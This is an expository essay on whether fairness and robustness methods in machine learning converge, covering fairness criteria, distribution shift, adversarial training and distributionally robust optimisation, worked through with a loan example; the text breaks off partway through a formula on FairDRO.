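# Whether methods for fairness and methods for robustness in machine learning are converging

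## What do fairness and robustness each ask of a model?

Fairness and robustness research in machine learning developed in response to different kinds of failure. Fairness research deals with models that serve some groups worse than others, such as a lending model that rejects reliable borrowers more often if they belong to a minority. Robustness research deals with models that work on the data their developers tested them on but fail elsewhere, because the population has changed or someone has tampered with the input. Since about 2018, researchers have noticed that methods in the two areas often rest on the same mathematics, and some now describe the areas as two views of one problem. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact account of what each area requires of a model.

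Most of the work in both areas concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes the available facts $X$ about a case and returns a guess $\hat Y$ at something unknown, $Y$. For a bank, $X$ might hold an applicant's income, debts and credit history, and $Y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if they would default. Many classifiers first compute a score $S$, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and approve everyone whose score is above some threshold.

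To train a classifier, a developer chooses a loss $\ell(f(X),Y)$, a number that grows with the badness of the guess. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

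An average over a dataset gives every example the same weight, so a small group has little effect on the result. Suppose a bank checks its model on 1,000 applicants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The model errs on 5% of the majority (45 people) and 25% of the minority (25 people), so its average error is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. A manager who sees only the average cannot tell that minority applicants face five times the error rate. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, by Słowik and Bottou, starts from the observation that a low average error over a whole dataset can coexist with poor performance on notable parts of it.

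The two groups of applicants are examples of protected groups. Members of a protected group share an attribute, such as sex or race, and researchers compare a model's behaviour across these groups. The letter $A$ stands for the attribute. Deleting $A$ from the data seldom stops a model from inferring it from other data. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), gives the example of browsing history. Women may be very slightly more likely to visit a particular website. One such visit is useless for guessing someone's sex, but a whole browsing history contains enough of these hints to allow a good guess.

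### Five definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. The plainest is demographic parity, or independence, which requires the model to approve people at the same rate in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)\quad\text{for all groups } a,b.$$

Under demographic parity, a bank that approves 60% of majority applicants must also approve 60% of minority applicants. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections and credits *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) with making the case earlier. First, a bank can satisfy the criterion by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which can happen without malice if it has little data on the second group. Second, the criterion rules out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups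 repay at different rates.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds, or separation, as a replacement. It compares only people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y\in\{0,1\}.$$

For instance, the bank approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default in every group. A perfect predictor always satisfies this condition. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Both versions depend on the label, so satisfying them achieves little if past injustice has distorted it.

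Sufficiency turns the condition round. Among people with the same score, the true outcome must be equally frequent in every group:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=b).$$

One fairness criterion requires that, among loan applicants with the same score, the same fraction repay in each group. Ordinary training often satisfies this, at least approximately, without anyone aiming for it. Scores meet the criterion if they are calibrated within each group, meaning that 70% of the people in the group who score 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. *Classification* trains a standard random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and finds that its scores are nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This result depends on group membership being predictable from the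 data the model uses.

These three criteria conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose that 80% of the majority would repay but only 50% of the minority, and that the bank above approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both groups. Equalised odds holds. The bank approves $0.8\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=66\%$ of the majority and $0.8\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=45\%$ of the minority, so demographic parity fails. About 97% of approved majority applicants repay, compared with about 89% of approved minority applicants, so sufficiency, applied to the decisions, also fails. With a yes-or-no outcome and different base rates, a classifier that is informative but imperfect can satisfy at most one of the three criteria. Anyone who claims that robust training makes a model "fair" therefore has to say which criterion they mean.

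Risk parity is about losses. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid A=b],$$

and the loan model, with 5% errors in one group and 25% in the other, clearly violates it. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, point out that the US standards agency NIST implicitly used this criterion when it compared the error rates of face recognition systems on Black and white people. Risk parity can hide a good deal, because it adds different mistakes together. Two groups may both have a 10% error rate when one group's errors are refusals of reliable borrowers and the other's are approvals of people who default.

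Some researchers care less about equality between groups than about the worst-off group, and try to make its error as low as they can. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls and connect it with settings such as medicine, where giving up accuracy for parity is often unacceptable. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it is lowest, which is 75% for the loan model.

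Individual fairness does without groups. Dwork and colleagues assume a distance $d(x,x')$ that measures how different two people are in the respects that matter for the task, and they let the classifier $M$ assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The condition is

$$D\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\le d(x,x')\quad\text{for every pair } x,x',$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Mathematicians know this as a Lipschitz condition: the output can change no faster than the input. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, and $D$ is the ordinary statistical distance, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. Everything then hangs on the choice of $d$. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one.

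### Five ways for the data to go wrong

The guarantees of ordinary training assume that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution $p$ and the distribution in use $q$, so that $p(x,y)\neq q(x,y)$. The problem has no solution in general, because $q$ need not have anything in common with $p$. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays the same.

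Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes and the meaning of each input does not:

$$p(x)\neq q(x),\qquad p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x).$$

A bank that opens a branch in a poorer town sees applicants with lower incomes, but an applicant with a given income and history is as likely to repay as before.

Label shift is the mirror image:

$$p(y)\neq q(y),\qquad p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y).$$

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses pneumonia to illustrate the difference between covariate shift and label shift. A hospital trains a model in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its data have pneumonia, and finds in January that the model flags 5%. The disease looks the same on an X-ray, but more people have it, so a cough is now stronger evidence of pneumonia. Assuming covariate shift would mean wrongly treating a cough as equally strong evidence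 in both months. Under label shift, the hospital can recover the new rate of disease without any new diagnoses by combining the model's January predictions with the pattern of mistakes it made on labelled data from the training period.

Barrainkua and colleagues think that most shifts in practice combine several kinds. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) deals with a disease whose frequency changes by different amounts in different age groups, while the symptoms stay the same for a given age and state of health. Barrainkua and colleagues also list concept shift, in which $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes, as when a recession makes people with unchanged incomes and histories default more often.

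Subpopulation shift is the kind that comes closest to fairness. The population is a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution $P_g$, and only the proportions change:

$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_g w_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{use}}=\sum_g w'_g P_g,\qquad w\neq w'.$$

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. One model classifies land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so its overall accuracy depends on the share of images from each continent. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which a model is applied in a wholly new environment, meaning a source or setting of data, such as a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set.

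A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. In symbols, for a feature $Z$ and environments $e$ and $e'$,

$$P(Y\mid Z,E=e)\neq P(Y\mid Z,E=e').$$

The standard example is a set of bird photographs in which nearly all the waterbirds appear against water and nearly all the landbirds against land. A model can score well on it by relying on the background, and then mistake a duck on a lawn for a landbird. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* that this shift can be described as a change in group proportions if the groups are the four combinations of bird and background, since waterbirds on land were already present but rare.

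Adversarial examples differ from all these cases because someone causes the error on purpose, by altering the input slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$, and they found a barely visible one for every sample in every network they tried. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them left a classifier right 51% of the time, whereas adversarial changes less than a tenth of that size reduced the accuracy of the models they targeted to zero. Researchers have since built many attacks and defences, and they still study the phenomenon, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

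The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made against the current model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way of making such examples quickly enough for this to be practical. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the procedure as a min-max problem:

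$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which the developer approximates by repeatedly moving the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and bringing it back into the permitted range after each step. The outer minimum is training, in which the developer adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered inputs, then attacks the adjusted model again. Mądry and colleagues trained models that reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried.

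A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to others, so "robust" needs a qualifier as much as "fair" does. Koh and colleagues cite models that handle blurred and noisy images well but do poorly on a new dataset, and a method that helps on a standard image dataset but consistently hurts performance on satellite images.

### The loan model under a change of population

Suppose the loan model stays the same but the bank's customers change until majority and minority applicants are equally numerous. The model still errs on 5% of one group and 25% of the other. Its average error is now the midpoint, 15%, more than double the 7% the bank measured.

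If $\pi$ is the minority's share of applicants, the average error in per cent is

$$5(1-\pi)+25\pi = 5+20\pi.$$

The slope of this line, 20, is the gap between the groups. A fairness researcher sees those 20 points as worse service for minority applicants, while a robustness researcher sees them as a measure of how far the bank's average can drift when its customers change. The average stays the same as $\pi$ changes only if the slope is zero, which is risk parity. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, use this connection to treat two familiar fairness measures, the loss of the worst group and the largest gap between groups, as measures of sensitivity to subpopulation shift.

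The argument needs each group's error rate to stay the same when the proportions change. Maity and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and remark that without it there is little point in enforcing parity during training, since the parity may not hold in use. Even when the assumption holds, overall error can stay constant at a high level. A model that errs on 25% of every group satisfies risk parity and has the same overall error whatever the proportions, but it is worse for 900 of the 1,000 applicants and better for none. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making one group worse off without making any group better off.

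### Where the two fields came from

Psychologists who studied educational tests worked out close relatives of today's fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. The most influential early criterion, according to *Classification*, was T. Anne Cleary's. A test score meets it if knowing a student's group does not improve a linear prediction of the outcome from the score. This condition follows from sufficiency. Computer scientists took up the subject much later, as banks, employers and courts began to rely on automated predictions in areas that discrimination law covers. The papers by Dwork and colleagues and by Hardt and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary.

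Robustness has roots in statistics and economics. Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald. Lipton and colleagues trace the study of unrepresentative samples to econometrics in the 1970s, notably James Heckman's work on selection bias. They credit Hidetoshi Shimodaira with proposing in 2000 to correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$. Adversarial examples became part of the subject in 2013.

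The two literatures had begun to mix by the turn of the decade. *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), treats membership of a protected group as if it were an environment. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, also turned to robustness. Its first edition was called *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, and its second, in December 2021, was called *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness*. The announcement for the second edition mentions parallels between individual fairness and guarantees that a model's output is stable near a given input, and lists as an open question how fairness guarantees hold up under distribution shift.

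### Three things "convergence" can mean

People who say the fields are converging may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Convergence may mean a shared formalism, in which a fairness criterion and a robustness condition turn out to be the same equation with different variable names. Liu and colleagues make this kind of argument by comparing definitions from the two literatures and showing that some reduce to others. The loan model's slope is a small example. Claims of this kind can be settled by proof alone.

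People who say the methods are converging may mean that developers use the same training procedures for both purposes. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of representation learning, in which a model translates its inputs into an internal description. Robustness researchers train this description to contain no information about the environment, and fairness researchers train it to contain no information about the protected attribute. Another possible example is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. However, a procedure used in both fields can still succeed in only one of them.

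The most ambitious claim is that achieving one goal also achieves the other, so a bank that makes its model fair also makes it robust, or the reverse. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) examines whether fairness interventions can overcome distribution shifts and whether methods for adapting a model to new data can reduce bias. If either is possible, it could save developers a great deal of work.

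Whether a fairness criterion keeps the loan model's average error stable when group sizes change depends on the criterion. Equalising the two groups' error rates would keep the average stable, as long as those rates held steady. Suppose instead that the bank aims for demographic parity, and its model approves 720 of the 900 majority applicants and 80 of the 100 minority applicants. Both groups have an approval rate of 80%, which satisfies the criterion exactly. The model can still be wrong about 45 majority applicants and 25 minority applicants, in which case its average error will rise from 7% to 15% when the groups become equal in size.

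## Do fair training and robust training minimise the same worst case?

The loan model errs on 5% of majority applicants and 25% of minority applicants. A robustness researcher who cannot tell how the bank's customers will change might ask how high the model's average error could go. It would reach 25% if every applicant came from the minority. A fairness researcher who cares about the worst-off group looks at that group's error rate, which is also 25%. The two numbers are equal for any model, because the average error under any mix of groups is a weighted average of the groups' error rates. It can never exceed the largest of those rates, and it equals the largest when that group makes up the whole population.

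Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model against a worst case of this kind:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution that the developer wants the model to withstand. If it contains only the training distribution $P$, DRO reduces to ordinary training. If it contains all mixtures of the known groups, the robustness researcher and the fairness researcher have the same objective. Their objectives can still differ if nobody knows who belongs to which group, or if the fairness researcher wants equality between groups.

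### Three loan models

Suppose the bank can choose among three models, named after their error rates in the majority and the minority.

| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average error now (900 and 100 applicants) | Worst average under any mix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/25 | 5% | 25% | 7% | 25% | 20 points |
| 12/14 | 12% | 14% | 12.2% | 14% | 2 points |
| 15/15 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |

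Ordinary training picks the model with majority/minority risks of 5/25, and worst-group training picks 12/14. Strict risk parity rules out both and leaves 15/15, which is worse than 12/14 for both groups. Replacing 12/14 with 15/15 is levelling down, since it closes the gap without helping anyone, whereas replacing 5/25 with 15/15 does help minority applicants.

Researchers call the aim of worst-group training minimax fairness, the subject of *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), or max-min fairness when they measure accuracy rather than error. It permits inequality between groups, but it never ranks a model above one that is better for every group, because the worse model has a higher maximum error. Parity criteria can rank the worse model higher, since they depend only on differences between groups.

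If the minority share is $\pi$, the average errors of 5/25, 12/14 and 15/15 are $5+20\pi$, $12+2\pi$ and 15 per cent. Only the 15/15 average stays the same as $\pi$ changes, but this stability is of no use to the bank because 12/14 has a lower average error at every $\pi$. The lines for 5/25 and 12/14 cross at $\pi=7/18$, or about 39%. A bank that is confident the minority share will stay below that level makes fewer mistakes with 5/25.

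Minimax fairness can increase the total number of errors. With the bank's present customers, moving from error rates of 5% for the majority and 25% for the minority to 12% and 14% cuts wrong decisions about minority applicants from 25 to 14 but raises those about majority applicants from 45 to 108. Philosophers and economists criticised Rawls's theory of justice on similar grounds. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, base their method on Rawls and accept that it inherits the standard criticisms of his theory, including extreme risk aversion.

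If a developer can trade one group's error smoothly against another's, worst-group training tends to end up near parity, because it can give up some accuracy on better-off groups to improve accuracy on the worst-off. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) shows this with a linear classifier. Ordinary training classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. A gap remains when the worst-off group's error cannot be reduced further, as with 12/14. Liu and colleagues observe that worst-group accuracy often remains below average accuracy in experiments, so these methods do not reach risk parity in practice.

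### Groups that nobody has recorded

Worst-group training requires group labels, which developers often lack. US rules require lenders to lend fairly but generally forbid them to ask applicants about race or sex, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. A developer can still bound every group's loss by assuming only a minimum group size.

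The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses. It is at least as high as the mean loss of every group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the population, whoever its members are. If a group contains $k$ of the $n$ people, with $k \geq \alpha n$, its mean loss cannot exceed the mean of the $k$ highest losses, which in turn cannot exceed the mean of the $\alpha n$ highest losses.

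The argument also works for distributions. If a group has share $\alpha_k\ge\alpha$, then $P=\alpha_kP_k+(1-\alpha_k)P_{\text{rest}}$, so $\alpha_kP_k$ can nowhere exceed $P$. The density of $P_k$ relative to $P$ is therefore at most $1/\alpha_k$, which is at most $1/\alpha$, and $P_k$ belongs to the set

$$\mathcal Q_\alpha=\Big\{Q:\ \frac{dQ}{dP}\le\frac1\alpha\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution in this set puts all its weight on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses. Hence

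$$R_k(\theta)\;\le\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)\;=\;\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $R_k$ is the group's expected loss and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The last form is convenient for training. The developer looks for a threshold $\eta$, ignores everyone whose loss is below it, and penalises the excess of everyone else.

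The bound holds even for groups that nobody has thought of, but it can be very loose. Suppose the bank counts errors and sets $\alpha=10\%$. Under 5/25, the 100 worst-served applicants include all 70 whom the model gets wrong, so the bound is 70%, although the minority's true error rate is 25%. Under 12/14 there are 122 errors, so the bound is 100%. A bank that minimised this bound would choose 5/25, as ordinary training does, because with plain error counts the worst 10% combines mistakes from both groups. Training usually uses graded losses, which also depend on how confident a wrong prediction was, and the worst fraction can then be more informative. The bound is tightest when losses vary a lot between groups and little within them.

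### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues used DRO without group labels on a problem that unfolds over time. A speech recogniser that understands a minority accent badly will lose some speakers of that accent. They then contribute less data to the next version, which may serve them worse still. The model is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,$$

where $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, and $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises. After every round the developer retrains on whoever is left.

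A model that starts out fair may become unfair over repeated rounds of training. Suppose half the users want the system to output $-1$ and half want $1$, and each user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. Ordinary training outputs the average, 0, which treats both halves alike. If chance makes one half slightly larger, the average moves towards it, more users from the other half leave the system, and the average moves further in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the fair output, 0, is unstable when the retention rate is $e^{-\text{loss}}$.

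Their remedy replaces the CVaR set with a chi-square ball,

$$\mathcal Q_r=\Big\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2\Big]\le r\Big\}.$$

A group with share $\alpha$ has a relative density between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that averages 1, so its chi-square distance from $P$ is at most $1/\alpha-1$. A radius of 9 therefore covers every group with a share of at least 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues use the radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 81 here. Their radius also covers these groups for any $\alpha$ up to one half, but it makes the bound looser. They chose the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimise and did better in their trials than similar sets. In practice, the developer fixes a threshold $\eta$ and minimises $\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]$, so large losses count disproportionately. If this keeps the worst loss low enough in each round, no group's share falls below the assumed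 minimum, and the guarantee still holds in the next round.

In a simulation with two equally large clusters of users, ordinary training rapidly lost accuracy on one cluster after about 300 rounds in most runs. DRO kept accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They built ten systems, five with each training method, on datasets with different proportions of the two dialects. A thousand paid workers then retyped tweets using one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. When the researchers used these answers to simulate how use would change over time, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the majority dialect. Because the workers were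 retyping other people's tweets and nobody actually left a service, the experiment is better evidence about which system suits each dialect than about how real users behave over time.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that DRO is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss minority it protects may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. In the loan model, for example, most of the errors behind the 70% bound concern majority applicants.

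### Minorities and mistakes

A person with a high loss may belong to a neglected group or may have the wrong label. Classical robust statistics gives outliers less weight, whereas DRO gives them more, although both kinds of method are called robust. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could be fair to unknown groups and also resist bad data.

Lahoti and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of high loss by assuming that real groups leave a pattern in the data. Wrong labels scattered at random do not. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, trains two models in alternation. A learner predicts the label. An adversary sees each example's features and label and outputs a number $f_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1, which sets the example's weight:

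$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The adversary adjusts $\phi$ to raise the learner's weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its own parameters to lower it. The 1 in the formula keeps every example's weight above zero. In the experiments the adversary was a linear model, so it could emphasise broad regions of the data but not pick out individual people at will.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the lowest AUC of any protected group rose from 0.867 with ordinary training to 0.881 with their method. The DRO method of Hashimoto and colleagues reached 0.843 with its original tuning and 0.869 when tuned for overall AUC. On law school data, the researchers' method raised the lowest AUC from 0.790 to 0.798, while DRO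 reached at most 0.683. On COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended, their method lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658.

Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model could infer race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult but only 61% on COMPAS. The 90% is only slightly better than guessing "white" every time, since about 86% of the people in Adult are white according to *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

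Reweighting did not solve the problem of bad labels either. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random, both reweighting and DRO performed worse, though DRO deteriorated much more sharply once the share of wrong labels exceeded the minimum group size it assumed. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another remedy, discarding a fraction of the highest losses before applying DRO. This protects against mislabelled examples but may also discard a small minority. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports experiments on small photographs with 10% and 20% of labels corrupted, in which giving extra weight to high-loss examples still worked better than giving it to random ones. The proposed explanation is that the losses of mislabelled examples fluctuate during training, while those of neglected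 groups stay high. Lahoti and colleagues' results suggest that this cannot be relied on when too many labels are wrong.

### Training on the worst known group

If the developer has group labels, they can drop the loose bounds and use mixtures of the actual groups, a method called Group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, partly because the proportions of these groups may change as clinical practice changes.

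The best-known version comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\Delta$ is the set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Jumping straight to the worst group at each step makes training unstable, so the algorithm moves the weights gradually:

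1. Give each group a starting weight.
2. Measure the groups' losses on some training examples and update the weights by
$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$
where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Adjust the model to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_gL_g$, then return to step 2.

If both groups of loan applicants start at a weight of 0.5 and $\eta=1$, a loss of 0.05 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority raises the minority's weight to about 0.55. The weight keeps rising for as long as the minority has the higher loss. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. For convex losses, where every local minimum is global, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error of the averaged solution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. That guarantee does not cover neural networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026)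 proves a guarantee for a non-convex problem, but only for a single neuron.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks. Waterbirds is the set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions in the training data, so a model that relies on them can misclassify other pairs.

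At first, with standard settings, Group DRO barely helped on two of the tasks. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without it, and on MultiNLI accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%. Waterbirds improved more, from 60.0% to 76.9%. The gains were limited because large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. A model with zero loss on every training example minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss, so the choice of objective stops mattering. The models failed only on new examples from the rare groups.

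The remedy was strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues either increased a penalty on large parameters by several orders of magnitude or stopped training early. The model then had to make some errors in training, and the objective determined which groups they fell in. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for Group DRO. Because small groups are easier to overfit, a further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

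After a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with the simpler method of sampling every group equally often. The entries below are worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
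| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the two image tasks but fails on MultiNLI, where Group DRO helps considerably. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Group DRO requires a group label for every training and validation example, which often means labelling by hand.

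### Would a better dataset do the same job?

Equal sampling is ordinary training on a different dataset. If some mix of data always led ordinary training to the DRO solution, a developer could use that mix instead of DRO. Słowik and Bottou worked out how far this is true.

At a local minimum of the worst-group loss, no small change to the model can lower every group's loss at once, since that would lower the maximum as well. It follows geometrically that some weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero. In other words, there is a mixture of the groups

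$$P_{\text{mix}}=\sum_g\lambda_gP_g$$

on which ordinary training would also see no slope at that point. The theorem requires finitely many groups whose expected losses are differentiable. A second version covers infinite families of distributions, provided nearly all the probability of every distribution lies within one bounded region and the gradients are bounded and vary smoothly.

With convex losses, a point with zero slope is a minimum, so ordinary training on $P_{\text{mix}}$ can find the DRO solution. With non-convex losses, the point may be a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and ordinary training ends at 1.0 under every weighting. Słowik and Bottou think such cases are rare in very large networks, where the loss surface tends to be flat or curve upwards, but they say this needs more evidence. The MultiNLI result shows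 only that equal weights fail, so it leaves open whether other weights would work.

There is also a result in the other direction. Every local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is a local minimum of the adjusted problem

$$\min_\theta\max_g\big(L_g(\theta)-r_g\big),$$

if $r_g$ is set to the loss that group $g$ has at that minimum. The $r_g$, which Słowik and Bottou call calibration coefficients, are allowances for how much loss is acceptable in each group. Choosing a data mix thus amounts to choosing allowances, whether or not the developer realises it.

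The right mix of the two groups depends on the available models, so no dataset is unbiased for every purpose. For ordinary training to favour the 12/14 model over the 5/25 model, the bank must give the minority more than 39% of the weight, so equal numbers from both groups are enough. If the 5/25 model erred on 20% of the minority instead of 25%, the threshold would be 54%, and ordinary training on a balanced dataset would still select the model that is worse for the minority.

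For this reason Słowik and Bottou advise developers to start by training a separate model for each group and recording its best achievable loss. If that loss is unacceptable for some group, DRO cannot help, and the developer should investigate the data or the model. For example, a group photographed with bad cameras would dominate the maximum, and DRO would give up a lot of accuracy on other groups for tiny gains on that one. If the losses are all acceptable, the developer can use them as the allowances $r_g$ and train one model that does nearly as well on every group. After a trial deployment, the developer should look through the examples with the lowest accuracy to find groups that the original list missed.

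### Aiming at parity

A developer who wants equality between groups needs a different objective, and risks levelling down. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method with Min-Diff, which penalises differences between groups. Min-Diff kept the gaps in false positives between men and women small, at 0.02 to 0.05. On the Adult dataset, however, its lowest group AUC was 0.835, against 0.867 with ordinary training, and its overall AUC was about five points lower. On the law school data Min-Diff gave the best result for the worst-off group, at 0.805, so a parity penalty does not always harm that group.

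FairDRO, which Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, introduced, turns Group DRO into a method for parity. It makes two changes. It compares groups separately within each true label, so that with two labels the target is equalised odds. It also allows negative weights. For each label, the weights must add up to 1 and lie within a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ around equal weights. The worst case then has a simple form:

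$$\max_{q\in\mathcal Q_\rho}\sum_a q_aL_a=\bar L+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(L_a)},$$

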